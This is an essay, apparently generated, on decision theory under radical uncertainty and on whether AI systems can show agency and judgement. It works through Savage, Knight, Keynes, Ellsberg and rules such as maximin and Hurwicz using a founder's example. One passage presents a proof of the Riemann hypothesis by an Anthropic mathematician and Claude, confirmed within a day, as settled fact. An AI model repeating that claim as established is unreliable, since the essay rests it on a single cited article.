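# Whether artificial systems can exhibit agency and judgement under radical uncertainty

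## The question and the standard theory of decision

Radical uncertainty is uncertainty in which the probabilities, the list of possibilities or the description of the problem is missing. People face it when they fund a new kind of company or treat a previously unknown disease. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial systems can exhibit agency and judgement in such situations. Agency here means the capacity to act, as a person does, rather than merely move like a falling stone. Judgement means the capacity to determine what kind of situation one is in, and what matters in it, when no given rule settles this. Many writers hold that decisions under radical uncertainty require both, and that a computer program can have neither. The dispute is older than present AI, but it matters more in practice now that companies sell programs that pursue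 goals over many steps with little supervision.

It helps to begin with the theory of decision that applies when nothing is missing.

### A founder's decision

A founder has an idea for a product that nobody yet sells. She can build it herself, license the idea to an established firm, or wait. Since the market does not exist, there are no sales figures to consult. Suppose that only two things can happen, namely that customers adopt the product or that they do not, and that she can put the worth of each result to her on a single scale:

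| | Customers adopt | Customers do not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −60 |
| License | 40 | 10 |
| Wait | 15 | 15 |

Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gave tables of this kind their standard vocabulary. The rows are acts, and the columns are states of the world, each a description that leaves "no relevant aspect undescribed". The states are mutually exclusive and together cover every case. The cells contain outcomes (Savage's word was "consequences"), which may include anything the person cares about, such as money, health or the approval of friends. Formally, an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state, so the theory treats "build" as only the pair 100 and −60. These numbers are utilities, which measure how much the founder values each outcome and need not be sums of money.

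To compare the acts she needs one further ingredient, a probability for each state. The expected utility of an act is then the utility of its outcome in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state, and summed. For an act A and states S₁ to Sₙ:

EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(A, S₁) + … + p(Sₙ) · u(A, Sₙ)

As Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, puts the requirement, a rational agent prefers acts with higher expected utility and chooses one for which it is highest. Writing p for the probability that customers adopt, the founder's three acts come to:

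- Build: 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60
- License: 40p + 10(1 − p) = 30p + 10
- Wait: 15p + 15(1 − p) = 15

Building is best when 160p − 60 exceeds 30p + 10, which happens when p is above about 0.54. Waiting is best when 30p + 10 is less than 15, which happens when p is below 1/6. Between these two thresholds, licensing is best. She therefore needs to estimate p only well enough to know which of the three ranges it falls in. Near a threshold, though, a small difference in p can change the best choice. At p = 0.5, licensing is worth 25 and building 20, while at p = 0.6, licensing is worth 28 and building 36.

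### Where the number comes from

Savage justified choosing by this sum by starting from preferences among acts and laying down conditions that a consistent person's preferences should meet. One is that they form an ordering, without cycles. Another rests on what he called the sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republicans would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrats would win, so he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage proved that a person whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, using a single set of probabilities and a scale of utilities.

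The theorem lets a defender of the theory answer a founder who protests that nobody can tell her p. She does not need a record of past launches, because the probability measures her own confidence. If her choices are consistent and the payoffs are as in the table, her decision to build shows that her p was at least 0.54. But this is little help to her in deciding, because an observer infers p from her choice and she wanted p in order to choose. Consistency does not determine p either. A founder with p = 0.3 who licenses and a founder with p = 0.7 who builds can both satisfy all of Savage's conditions. Svetlova and van Elst (2012) point out in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* that Savage's model does not cover where subjective probabilities come from or whether they are any good. Savage thought of the theory mainly as a way to check his own decisions for consistency.

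In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) holds that maximising expected utility is essentially the correct rule wherever a person can draw up the table and reach a judgement about every number in it. Where she cannot, which he thinks is quite often, he calls the theory "not false, but inapplicable". This conclusion seems right. There are other rules for choosing without probabilities, but they also need a table.

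### When the table is incomplete

The founder's table may be wrong in ways that changing p cannot fix, and Savage foresaw some of these problems. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage's remedy is to split each state of the egg in two, one for each possibility, which gives four columns. The founder can do the same if she is unsure whether her patent will hold. She can also add rows. Savage treated a whole plan as a single act, so "wait, and build if a rival finds customers" gets its own row, separate from simply waiting.

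These repairs work only for gaps she has noticed. She can't add a column for a use of the product that nobody has thought of, or for a law that nobody expects. The economist Mark Machina, whom Svetlova and van Elst quote, suggested that someone who expects the unexpected can at best add a last state labelled "none of the above", with a very ill-defined consequence.

That column can change which option has the higher expected value. If the founder gives it a probability of 0.1, and gives adoption a probability of 0.6 if one of the two original states obtains, the original columns contribute 32.4 to the expected value of building and 25.2 to that of licensing. Building then leads by 7.2, but licensing overtakes it if building is more than 72 points worse in the unlisted case. A gap that large is not extreme, since building is already 70 points worse than licensing when customers stay away.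 Yet she has no basis for saying whether the true difference is 72 or 10, or whether it favours building, because she does not know what the column contains.

The standard theory also assumes that the states are independent of the acts, which can be false. Bradley gives the example of insurance, which can make people less careful and so raise the chance of the loss it covers. The problem is worse for the founder, because whether customers adopt a new kind of product depends partly on whether somebody builds it and how hard they push it. She would be helping to bring about the state she is trying to predict. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory removes the formal difficulty by letting the probabilities of the states depend on the act, but she then needs two unknown numbers (the probability of adoption if she builds the product and the probability if a bigger firm does) instead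 of one.

Somebody also had to choose the rows and columns, without help from the formula. Savage confined his theory to "small worlds", in which one can consider every relevant possibility in advance. He suspected that selecting such a world is "a matter of judgment and experience" for which nobody can state complete and sharp general principles. If he was right, a decision can require judgement before there is anything to calculate, which raises the question of whether a machine could supply that judgement.

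### Artificial systems and algorithms

The founder could give her problem to several different kinds of machine. The simplest is a program, such as a spreadsheet, in which a programmer has written every rule. It will compute the three expected utilities without error, but only if the cell for p contains a value.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes neural networks as layers of connected nodes that learn a task from examples, whereas older software relied on hand-written instructions. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and researchers still understand them poorly.

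A language model is a large neural network that its developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They then train it further, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. If asked for the probability that customers will adopt the founder's product, a model will normally give a figure, with reasons. It can therefore fill the empty cell, but the figure may deserve no more trust than a guess.

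Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a model combined with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and take a series of steps towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves the term for AI that can make plans, adapt over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and affect its surroundings, all with little or no human oversight. The goals can be very broad. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products already in use, included only systems that could pursue objectives as open as "make money". There is no standard definition, even among leading companies. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks for a user, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process. All these definitions sort products by what they can do. They were not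 meant to settle whether a product is an agent in the philosopher's sense, so that question remains open even when a product is called an AI agent.

All four kinds of system run algorithms, and many of the arguments about machine agency concern algorithms as such. An algorithm is a procedure that a universal Turing machine can carry out. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. A universal Turing machine can read the instructions of any other Turing machine from its tape and follow them, so it serves as a simple model of the modern computer. Turing meant to capture what a human clerk can do by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a rote method as one that consists of finitely many exact instructions,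 produces its result in finitely many steps if the clerk makes no error, needs only pencil and paper, and "demands no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from the clerk. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every such method.

The last of those conditions applies only to the clerk. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand would need no insight into chess, and the moves might still be superb. The definition leaves open whether the procedure as a whole can amount to insight.

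A system that learns is still algorithmic. Nobody wrote the rules in a neural network, but the training that produced its weights is an algorithm, and so is the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Even the random numbers a language model uses to pick among likely words usually come from an algorithm. If no algorithm can judge, then a trained network cannot judge simply by running one, however it got its weights.

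### Three questions, and two kinds of limit

Suppose the founder puts an AI agent in her place, with access to her accounts and authority to sign contracts. The first question is whether the system faces radical uncertainty at all, or whether its designers have already fixed every possibility it can take into account. The second is whether the system acts when it signs a licence, or whether the act belongs to the founder who set it going. The third is whether it can judge, for example whether it could tell that the table in front of it is the wrong one. An answer to one question does not settle the others. Someone could accept that the system acts but deny that it judges, or hold that it faces the same uncertainty as the founder but does nothing about it that counts as action.

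People disagree about this partly because they attach different conditions to the words "agent" and "judgement". They also disagree about whether a system's performance alone could ever settle the question, or whether what produces it must also be of the right kind. Some are discussing the machines of their own time, while others mean any machine that runs a program.

The claim that no algorithm could do this is much stronger than the claim that no present system does. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed mathematical and scientific problems requiring novel insight among the tasks that, most experts agreed, general-purpose AI could not perform. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since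 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day. The February list was a fair report of expert opinion, but on this point it was out of date nine months later.

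For comparison, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is provable. Faster chips and better training cannot change this. Church and Turing defined exactly what an algorithm is and gave an argument that covers every algorithm, including those nobody has written, rather than examining machines one by one. The result also applies to people insofar as they work by rote.

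A claim that no algorithm could act or judge is equally general and needs the same kind of support. No number of failures can establish it, since the next system may succeed. A single clear success would refute both this claim and the weaker one about present systems. Clear success is harder to define for judgement than for a proof in Lean, where a program can check every line.

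## What radical uncertainty is

Radical uncertainty can come from missing probabilities, missing possibilities or an unsettled description of the problem. An argument against one of these often does not apply to another, so it helps to separate them before asking whether radical uncertainty is real.

### Grades of uncertainty

| Grade | What the decision-maker lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Only the knowledge of which outcome will occur | The throw of a fair die |
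| Ambiguity | The probabilities as well | Whether two countries will be at war within twenty years |
| Unawareness | Some of the outcomes or options | Relativity, for a physicist of Newton's time |
| Open description | A settled account of what the problem is | Whether a founder is selling a product or still looking for a use for it |

Under risk, not knowing how a single case will turn out does little harm. A champagne maker cannot say which bottles will burst in the cellar, but if the proportion stays constant, she can add the loss to her price. Under ambiguity, people know the possible outcomes but have no such proportion to rely on. For example, a war will either happen or not, but one well-informed person may put the chance at 5 per cent and another at 30, and they have no record of similar cases with which to settle the disagreement.

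Uncertainty is more radical still when people are unaware of a possibility. The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, remarks that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for not exploring the possibility that velocities near the speed of light do not add in the ordinary way. The possibility never occurred to Newton, so he could not assign it even a low probability. People can also be unaware of some of their options. The founder comparing building, licensing and waiting may never think of giving the product away and charging for repairs.

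When it is unclear how to describe a decision problem, the difficulty arises before anyone can list the options and outcomes. Suppose a founder designed a device for kitchens, but the only people who ask about it work in hospitals. She can treat this as a disappointing launch, in which customers either adopt the device or don't, or as a search for the right use. These descriptions lead to decision tables with different rows and columns, and she could not turn the first table into the second by adding rows.

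The way possibilities are described also affects the probabilities assigned to them. John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, showed this for the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities when one has no reason to favour any of them. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the size of countries is guessing where a stranger lives. If she lists France, Great Britain and Ireland separately, the rule makes all three equally likely, so the British Isles are twice as likely as France. If she lists the British Isles as one place, the rule makes them exactly as likely as France, even though she knows no more than before.

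### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all. Predictable losses, such as a known proportion of bottles bursting, cannot explain profit, because they become a cost like wages and competition brings the price down to the cost. Knight therefore looked for a kind of ignorance that nobody can turn into a cost in this way.

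Knight distinguished three bases for a probability. The first is calculation, as when a person works out the chance of a six on a perfect die without throwing it. The second is counting similar cases. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a fire in this way, but can group similar buildings and count how many burn. The third, which Knight called an estimate, is made without a valid class of similar cases. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works, who does some figuring but faces a situation so nearly unique that he cannot tabulate enough others like it to learn how often such judgements go wrong. Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the rest "uncertainty", and he traced profit to uncertainty.

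Later writers often make this distinction sharper than Knight did. He thought there were "all gradations" between a homogeneous group of insured lives and a unique exercise of judgement, and that the pure extremes probably never occur. He also accepted that the manufacturer puts a figure on his prospects. Knight thought the manufacturer estimates both the outcome and how far to trust that estimate, and that the manufacturer's record in other decisions gives some basis for the second estimate. He even conceded that when a person treats a single case as isolated, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to their conduct. He mentioned occurrences "unexpected by any one" only for completeness, as a further factor, so most of what he called uncertainty is ambiguity.

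Keynes came to the subject from logic. For him, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, so it belongs to an argument and not to an event. Some arguments have a numerical probability, as in a fair lottery. A person can only rank the probabilities of others. For example, a thunderstorm makes a walker less likely to get home alive, but not by any definite amount. Some probabilities cannot even be ranked. Keynes held that if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor as likely as not, and the choice of whether to take an umbrella is then arbitrary.

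Keynes supported this last claim with a comparison to similarity. Take a book bound in red morocco leather. A book in blue morocco and a book in red calf both resemble it more than a book in blue calf does. But there may be no answer to which of the two resembles it more, because one matches in material and the other in colour. Keynes thought that degrees of support can likewise lie on separate paths between impossibility and certainty. He also rejected the reply that the number exists and we merely don't know it. Someone who finds statistics on deaths by lightning has a new argument with its own probability, rather than a way to discover the probability of the old one.

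Sixteen years later, in *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) applied the idea to investment. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he considered the weather only moderately so. He added that practical people have to decide anyway, and so behave as if they had made a proper calculation.

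Knight and Keynes would advise the founder differently about p, the probability that customers adopt. Knight would let her write down 0.5, provided she remembers that the figure is not based on a class of similar cases and that her confidence in it matters as much as the figure itself. On Keynes's 1921 account, her evidence may not even support saying that adoption is more likely than not, in which case 0.5 misrepresents that evidence. Keynes's claim is the stronger one, because he held that some evidence does not support any number, whereas Knight's manufacturer has a number but cannot check it. A defender of Savage therefore most needs to answer Keynes.

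### Look before you leap

Savage used two proverbs to explain why he confined his theory to small worlds, in a passage quoted by his son, Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*. The theory corresponds to "Look before you leap", and the opposing view to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, looking before you leap means deciding in advance what to do in every situation that might arise. Savage held that nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess this way. It is feasible in a small world, but in a large world some decisions cannot be made until the situation arises, and he called using the theory there "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous".

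Binmore traces Savage's strong words about his own theory to how a person forms her prior, the probabilities she holds before new evidence arrives. In Binmore's reconstruction, Savage's decision-maker starts from gut feelings. She imagines each course that events might take, asks what she would then believe, and checks whether those beliefs are consistent with one another.

The founder can try this with a trial of her product. Intuitively, she gives adoption a probability of 0.4. She also feels that the testers are as likely as not to come back for more, and that the probability of adoption is 0.8 if they do and 0.3 if they do not. These figures are inconsistent, because half of 0.8 plus half of 0.3 is 0.55, not 0.4. She has to change whichever figure she trusts least. If she replaces the 0.4 with 0.55, her best act changes from licensing to building, which is slightly better at that probability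 (28 against 26.5).

Binmore calls this adjustment "massaging". Once she has done it for all the evidence she could ever receive, a single prior reproduces all her answers, and Bayes' rule only saves her from having to remember them. The rule gives the probability of E once F has happened as p(E and F) divided by p(F), so she must have considered every F. If something happens that she never considered, she has no p(F) to divide by, and she may reasonably rethink everything, including how likely she finds the old possibilities. A large world is one where nobody can work through all the possible evidence in advance, so the prior that the theory attributes to her does not exist yet.

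This reading explains why Savage could believe in his theory and still limit its scope, but it leaves some things unclear, including what makes a world large. The rules of chess fix every legal position, so the game has no unlisted possibilities. When Savage said his principle did not extend to chess, he must have meant that no player can work through all the positions. Yet Binmore writes that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition". Chess is small if the standard is whether somebody could list the possibilities in principle, and large if it is whether the decision-maker can examine them in practice. Savage's remark supports the second standard, which makes the size of a world depend partly on who is deciding.

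Binmore wants a classification of large worlds so that theorists can fit a rule to each kind, but he says none exists. There is also no formal model of how a person with limited time should decide which possibilities to examine closely. The second half of Savage's book covers a different set of ideas for large worlds, but Binmore notes in *Making decisions in large worlds* that those who know of it usually call it a failure.

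### Ellsberg's urn

A world can be tiny and still lack probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist, described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody has told you. You will draw one ball at random. First you choose between bets A and B, and then, for the same urn, between C and D:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
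|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A over B because they know that 30 balls win with A, while B might have no winning balls. They also choose D over C because they know that 60 balls win with D, while C might have as few as 30. Both times they choose the bet with the known chance of winning, and each choice looks sensible.

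Suppose that such a person assigns probabilities r, b and y to red, black and yellow, and that she maximises expected utility. If she prefers winning $100 to winning nothing, we can set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and that of winning $100 at 1 without affecting the argument.

- A is worth r and B is worth b. Choosing A means that r > b.
- C is worth r + y and D is worth b + y. Choosing D means that b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

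No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. The derivation does not depend on r being one third or on the person's attitude to risk.

She breaks the sure-thing principle. A and B both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, so yellow should not affect the choice between them. C and D both pay $100 if it is yellow. The two pairs are otherwise identical, so by Savage's conditions her preference in the first pair should carry over to the second.

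How much we can conclude from this pattern depends on why people choose this way. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) initially relied on answers he had collected "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Researchers have since found the same pattern in many experiments. But Binmore reports that he and his colleagues found very little of it when they took care to reduce suspicion that the experimenter was manipulating the draw, and that another researcher increased it merely by asking subjects whether they trusted the experimenter. Someone who suspects that the urn is rigged can make both choices without contradiction, because she expects few black balls if she bets on black and few yellow balls if she bets on yellow. She therefore assumes a different mix of balls for each bet.

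Suspicion may therefore account for part of the effect, but that does not show what a person who trusts the experimenter ought to do. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people keep to their choices after reflection, even when they understand the principle they are breaking. The statistician Howard Raiffa concluded instead that people need more practice in following Savage's conditions. The experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether people who break the conditions are making a mistake.

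### The case for denying that radical uncertainty is separate

Many Bayesians, who hold that rational belief takes the form of probabilities updated by Bayes' rule, deny that radical uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty. Their case is stronger than the urn example suggests. It goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* discussed Keynes's theory and then set out his own, and to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who reached the same idea independently.

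They began from action because any choice, even the founder's choice to wait, reveals something about how a person weighs the possibilities. Ellsberg, who states this case fairly before attacking it, borrows an example from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Two cricket captains agree that Australia will bat first if a die lands on one, and England otherwise. Shackle thought the only meaningful answer to the question of who will bat first was "We do not know". Ellsberg replies that most of us would say England and offer good odds. People also bet on elections and other events for which no frequencies exist.

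The next idea is coherence, which means pricing bets so that no one can guarantee you a loss. Imagine a ticket worth $1 if customers adopt and another worth $1 if they do not. If the founder will pay 60 cents for each, a bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20, and she loses 20 cents whatever happens. This trap is called a Dutch book. If she values each ticket at 40 cents and must sell at that price, the bookmaker buys both for 80 cents and collects $1. Only prices that add up to $1 are safe. *On rereading Savage* (2021) compares this to one person cutting and the other choosing, because the founder names the price and her opponent decides whether to buy or sell. The safe prices obey the laws of probability. Savage reached the same result from preferences among acts in general, without a bookmaker.

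The argument's conclusion is that a coherent person who has to act has probabilities, even if she cannot state them, and that all uncertainty is risk. Knight's concession about single cases helps this argument. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Ellsberg quotes, observed that Knight's uncertainties have "surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities".

A Bayesian can also explain why Ellsberg's unknown urns feel different from known ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, where every mixture from no red balls to 100 seems equally likely. For a single draw, the probability of red is one half in both. If a red ball is drawn from each and put back, the probability of red on the next draw is still one half for the first urn but rises to 0.67 for the second. The Bayesian knows less about the second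 urn, so the same evidence changes the probability more. This answers much of what Keynes said about the "weight" of evidence, by which he meant the amount of relevant evidence, as opposed to which way it points.

### Testing the premises

The argument depends on the founder already having the preferences from which an observer would infer her odds. If her one real decision is to license, the observer can infer from the table of payoffs only that her p lies between 1/6 and about 0.54. To get a single number, the observer needs her preferences among a great many imaginary bets, and she may not have such preferences. Binmore points out that the theory requires her to be ready to take one side or the other of any bet, and doubts that any financier or industrialist ever felt bound by that requirement.

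Without this requirement, the threat of a Dutch book is much weaker. Suppose she will buy either ticket at 30 cents or less, will sell either at 70 cents or more, and otherwise declines. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets gets at most 60 cents and owes her a dollar, and one who buys both pays at least $1.40 and collects a dollar. She is therefore safe from certain loss even though she has only a range of probabilities for adoption. Getting from the range to a single number requires Savage's further condition that she can rank every pair of acts, which Keynes denied when he said that some probabilities cannot be compared. A Bayesian may answer that she could work out a full ranking if she tried. Perhaps she could, but the number would then result from her deliberation and could not have guided it from the start.

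The argument also assumes a list of states. Two people cannot bet on an event that neither has conceived of, so unawareness leaves no odds to observe. Svetlova and van Elst (2014) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that a prior expresses ignorance about which event on a given list will occur, whereas a surprise, by definition, was not on the list. They note that much of the work meant to restore real uncertainty to economics has the same limitation, because it replaces the single prior with a set of priors but still assumes the list is complete. The founder can assign coherent odds to a "none of the above" column, but those odds do not tell her which act would do better if something unlisted happens.

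Finally, coherence is a weak test of whether a probability is accurate. Binmore gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky. Her bets may be perfectly consistent with one another and satisfy Savage's conditions, yet reveal probabilities quite unlike those of the wheel. Bayesians often reply that evidence will correct a bad prior. Theorems support this, but they require a finite list of states, a prior that rules none of them out, and continuing evidence from a source with stable chances. Someone who plays roulette every night for a year meets these conditions well enough, but the founder launches only once and so lacks that continuing evidence.

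She also cannot get a justified number by starting from complete ignorance and treating all possibilities as equally likely. Keynes used the volume of a substance to show why. Suppose we know only that a unit of mass takes up between 1 and 3 units of volume. By the principle of indifference, the volume is as likely to lie below 2 as above it. But we could also describe the substance by its density, which is 1 divided by the volume and so lies between 1/3 and 1. By the same principle, the density is as likely to lie above 2/3 as below it, which means the volume is as likely to lie below 1.5 as above it. Together, these results leave no chance that the volume lies between 1.5 and 2, which is absurd. Each description gives a coherent prior, but in our ignorance we have no reason to prefer one.

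The denial therefore succeeds in part. It shows that a person can act under ambiguity as if she had probabilities, and that she must still choose if she declines to name one. She can choose without probabilities, for example by picking the act with the best worst case. But the denial does not show that her evidence supports the number she acts on, and it does not apply to unawareness or to an open description. Reasonable people can still disagree about ambiguity, where the dispute is over whether a rational person must be able to rank every pair of acts. The standard defences of that requirement look weak when there is little evidence, but nobody has shown that meeting it does harm.

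### In the world or in the decision-maker

Knight imagined two men drawing from an urn of red and black balls. The first doesn't know the proportions, while the second knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If they have to bet, the first must treat the colours as equally likely, while the second puts red at 75 per cent. The urn is the same for both, but the first man faces ambiguity and the second faces risk because they know different things about it. A third man who could trace the movement of every ball would not need probabilities.

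Knight did not think that all uncertainty was like this. He argued that with a coin we know there is no reason to expect heads, rather than merely lacking one, and he took the success of probability in games of chance as a sign of real indeterminateness in the world. He admitted that a determinist could always reply that hidden causes settle each throw. The decision-maker need not resolve this, because she could not use causes that nobody can trace, even if they exist.

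Keynes held that probability is relative to a person's evidence and, in part, to the powers of human reasoning. If that is right, a reasoner with different powers could be entitled to a different degree of belief on the same evidence. Savage's chess example also suggests that the reasoner's powers matter, since a machine that examines more positions comes closer to looking before it leaps. Radical uncertainty then depends on both the problem and whoever faces it, so a claim that a decision involves radical uncertainty is incomplete unless we specify for whom.

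For an artificial system with records of ten thousand product launches, some of what is ambiguity for the founder might therefore be risk. How much depends on whether her product belongs with those launches. Knight observed that one can always form a class of similar cases by using a loose enough standard of similarity, and the records do not determine how loose the standard can be. Some of the information she lacks is also not in any record. Keynes's new invention becomes obsolete because of a later one, and a larger archive does not help until that later invention exists.

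A case can also lie outside a program's table because the programmer left out a well-known possibility, even though she could have supplied both the state and its probability.

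## Rules for deciding without probabilities

A decision-maker who has a table but no probabilities can still choose by rule. Statisticians and economists devised several such rules around 1950, and a spreadsheet can carry out all of them. If one of these rules were clearly correct, a program could deal with ambiguity as easily as with risk, but they lead to different choices on the founder's table.

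### Rules that use only the table

Maximin is the most cautious rule. It ranks each act by its worst outcome, so the founder chooses the act A with the highest value of

min over S of u(A, S)

Under maximin, the founder waits, because her worst outcome is 15 from waiting, 10 from licensing and −60 from building. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* traces the rule to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who adapted it from game theory, where it protects a player against an opponent, by putting uncertainty in the opponent's place. The rule is hard to defend here because the market is not trying to ruin the founder. She would have to wait even if a successful launch were worth a million instead of 100, since only each option's worst outcome counts. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) accepts that regulators sometimes lack probabilities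 and that maximin is then tempting, but he objects that removing the worst case can impose high costs, give up large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own.

Savage suggested minimising regret instead. The regret of an act in a state is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome that any act would have produced in that state:

r(A, S) = max over B of u(B, S) − u(A, S)

If customers adopt, the best outcome is 100, so the regrets are 0 for building, 60 for licensing and 85 for waiting. If they do not, the best outcome is 15, so the regrets are 75, 5 and 0. The largest regret is therefore 75 for building, 60 for licensing and 85 for waiting. Minimax regret selects the act whose largest regret is smallest, so she licenses.

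A drawback of this rule is that adding an option can reverse the choice between the existing ones. Suppose an investor offers to fund a much bigger launch, worth 130 if customers adopt and −100 if they do not. The best outcome under adoption is now 130, which raises the largest regret of licensing to 90 and that of waiting to 115. The largest regret of building stays at 75, and that of the investor's plan is 115. Under the rule, the founder should now turn the investor down and build on the original scale instead of licensing, although the payoffs of building and licensing have not changed. Her choice between them could therefore depend on whether she has thought of some other option.

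In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between hope and caution. M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, explains that he meant it for evidence too sparse to support any probabilities. The decision-maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1, a measure of her optimism, and scores each act by its best and worst outcomes:

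H(A) = α · (best outcome of A) + (1 − α) · (worst outcome of A)

When α, the weight on the best outcome, is 0, the rule is the same as maximin. At α = 0.5, building scores 20, licensing 25 and waiting 15, so she licenses. At α = 0.6, the scores are 36, 28 and 15, so she builds.

In this table, the Hurwicz score equals expected utility with p = α, because adoption is the best case for both building and licensing. But α describes the founder's attitude, not how likely her customers are to adopt. A bet worth 100 if customers stayed away and −60 if they adopted would have the same Hurwicz score as building, however likely she thought adoption was. According to *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), it is irrational to use this rule with anything but equal weights, so α would have to be 1/2 whatever the founder's attitude.

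Hurwicz also worked out, later with Kenneth Arrow, why a person with no idea of the probabilities might look only at the best and worst outcomes. His argument depends mainly on two conditions. The first is that it does not matter which state has which outcome. The second is that two states can be merged if each act being compared has the same outcome in both. Suppose one act is worth 10, 10 and 40 in three states, and another is worth 40, 40 and 10. Merging the first two states leaves 10 and 40 against 40 and 10, which are equally good by the first condition. By the same condition, 40, 40 and 10 is as good as 10, 40 and 40. A person who accepts both conditions must therefore be indifferent between 10, 10, 40 and 10, 40, 40, although the second is never worse and is 30 better in the middle state.

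If we add the condition that such an improvement must count in an option's favour, the conditions contradict one another, as M-Phi points out. A rule without probabilities therefore has to give up a condition that looks reasonable. The principle of indifference gives up the condition about merging, so its results change when someone divides the British Isles in two. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) had already compared the rival rules using axioms like these.

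### Sets of probabilities

The founder probably knows something about her customers, even if it does not amount to one number. Suppose she is confident only that the probability of adoption lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, let a decision-maker keep a whole set C of probabilities and value each act by its lowest expected utility within that set:

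V(A) = min over p in C of EU(A, p)

The expected utilities of building and licensing both rise with p, so the worst case is p = 0.2. The values are then −28 for building, 16 for licensing and 15 for waiting, so she licenses. If C contains only one probability, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility. If C contains every probability from 0 to 1, the rule gives the same choice as maximin here.

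| | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | Lowest expected utility, p from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −60 | 75 | 20 | 36 | −28 |
| License | 10 | 60 | 25 | 28 | 16 |
| Wait | 15 | 85 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Choice | Wait | License | License | Build | License |

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a theorem much like Savage's. They kept the requirement that a person can rank all acts, but weakened the condition that corresponds to the sure-thing principle. Her ranking of two acts must stay the same when each is mixed with the same guaranteed outcome, but it may change when each is mixed with some other act. They also added a condition called uncertainty aversion, which says that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a bet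 on either colour looks equally good to her. If a fair coin decides which colour wins, her chance is exactly one half whatever the urn contains, so she may well prefer this to either bet. A person whose preferences satisfy these and a few standard conditions chooses as if she were maximising the formula above. She can therefore make the choices that people usually make when betting on Ellsberg's urn.

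Like Savage's theorem, this one does not establish which probabilities the founder's evidence supports, yet her choice depends on the exact bottom of her range, though not on the top. If she lowers the bottom from 0.2 to 0.15, licensing is worth only 14.5 in the worst case and she should wait.

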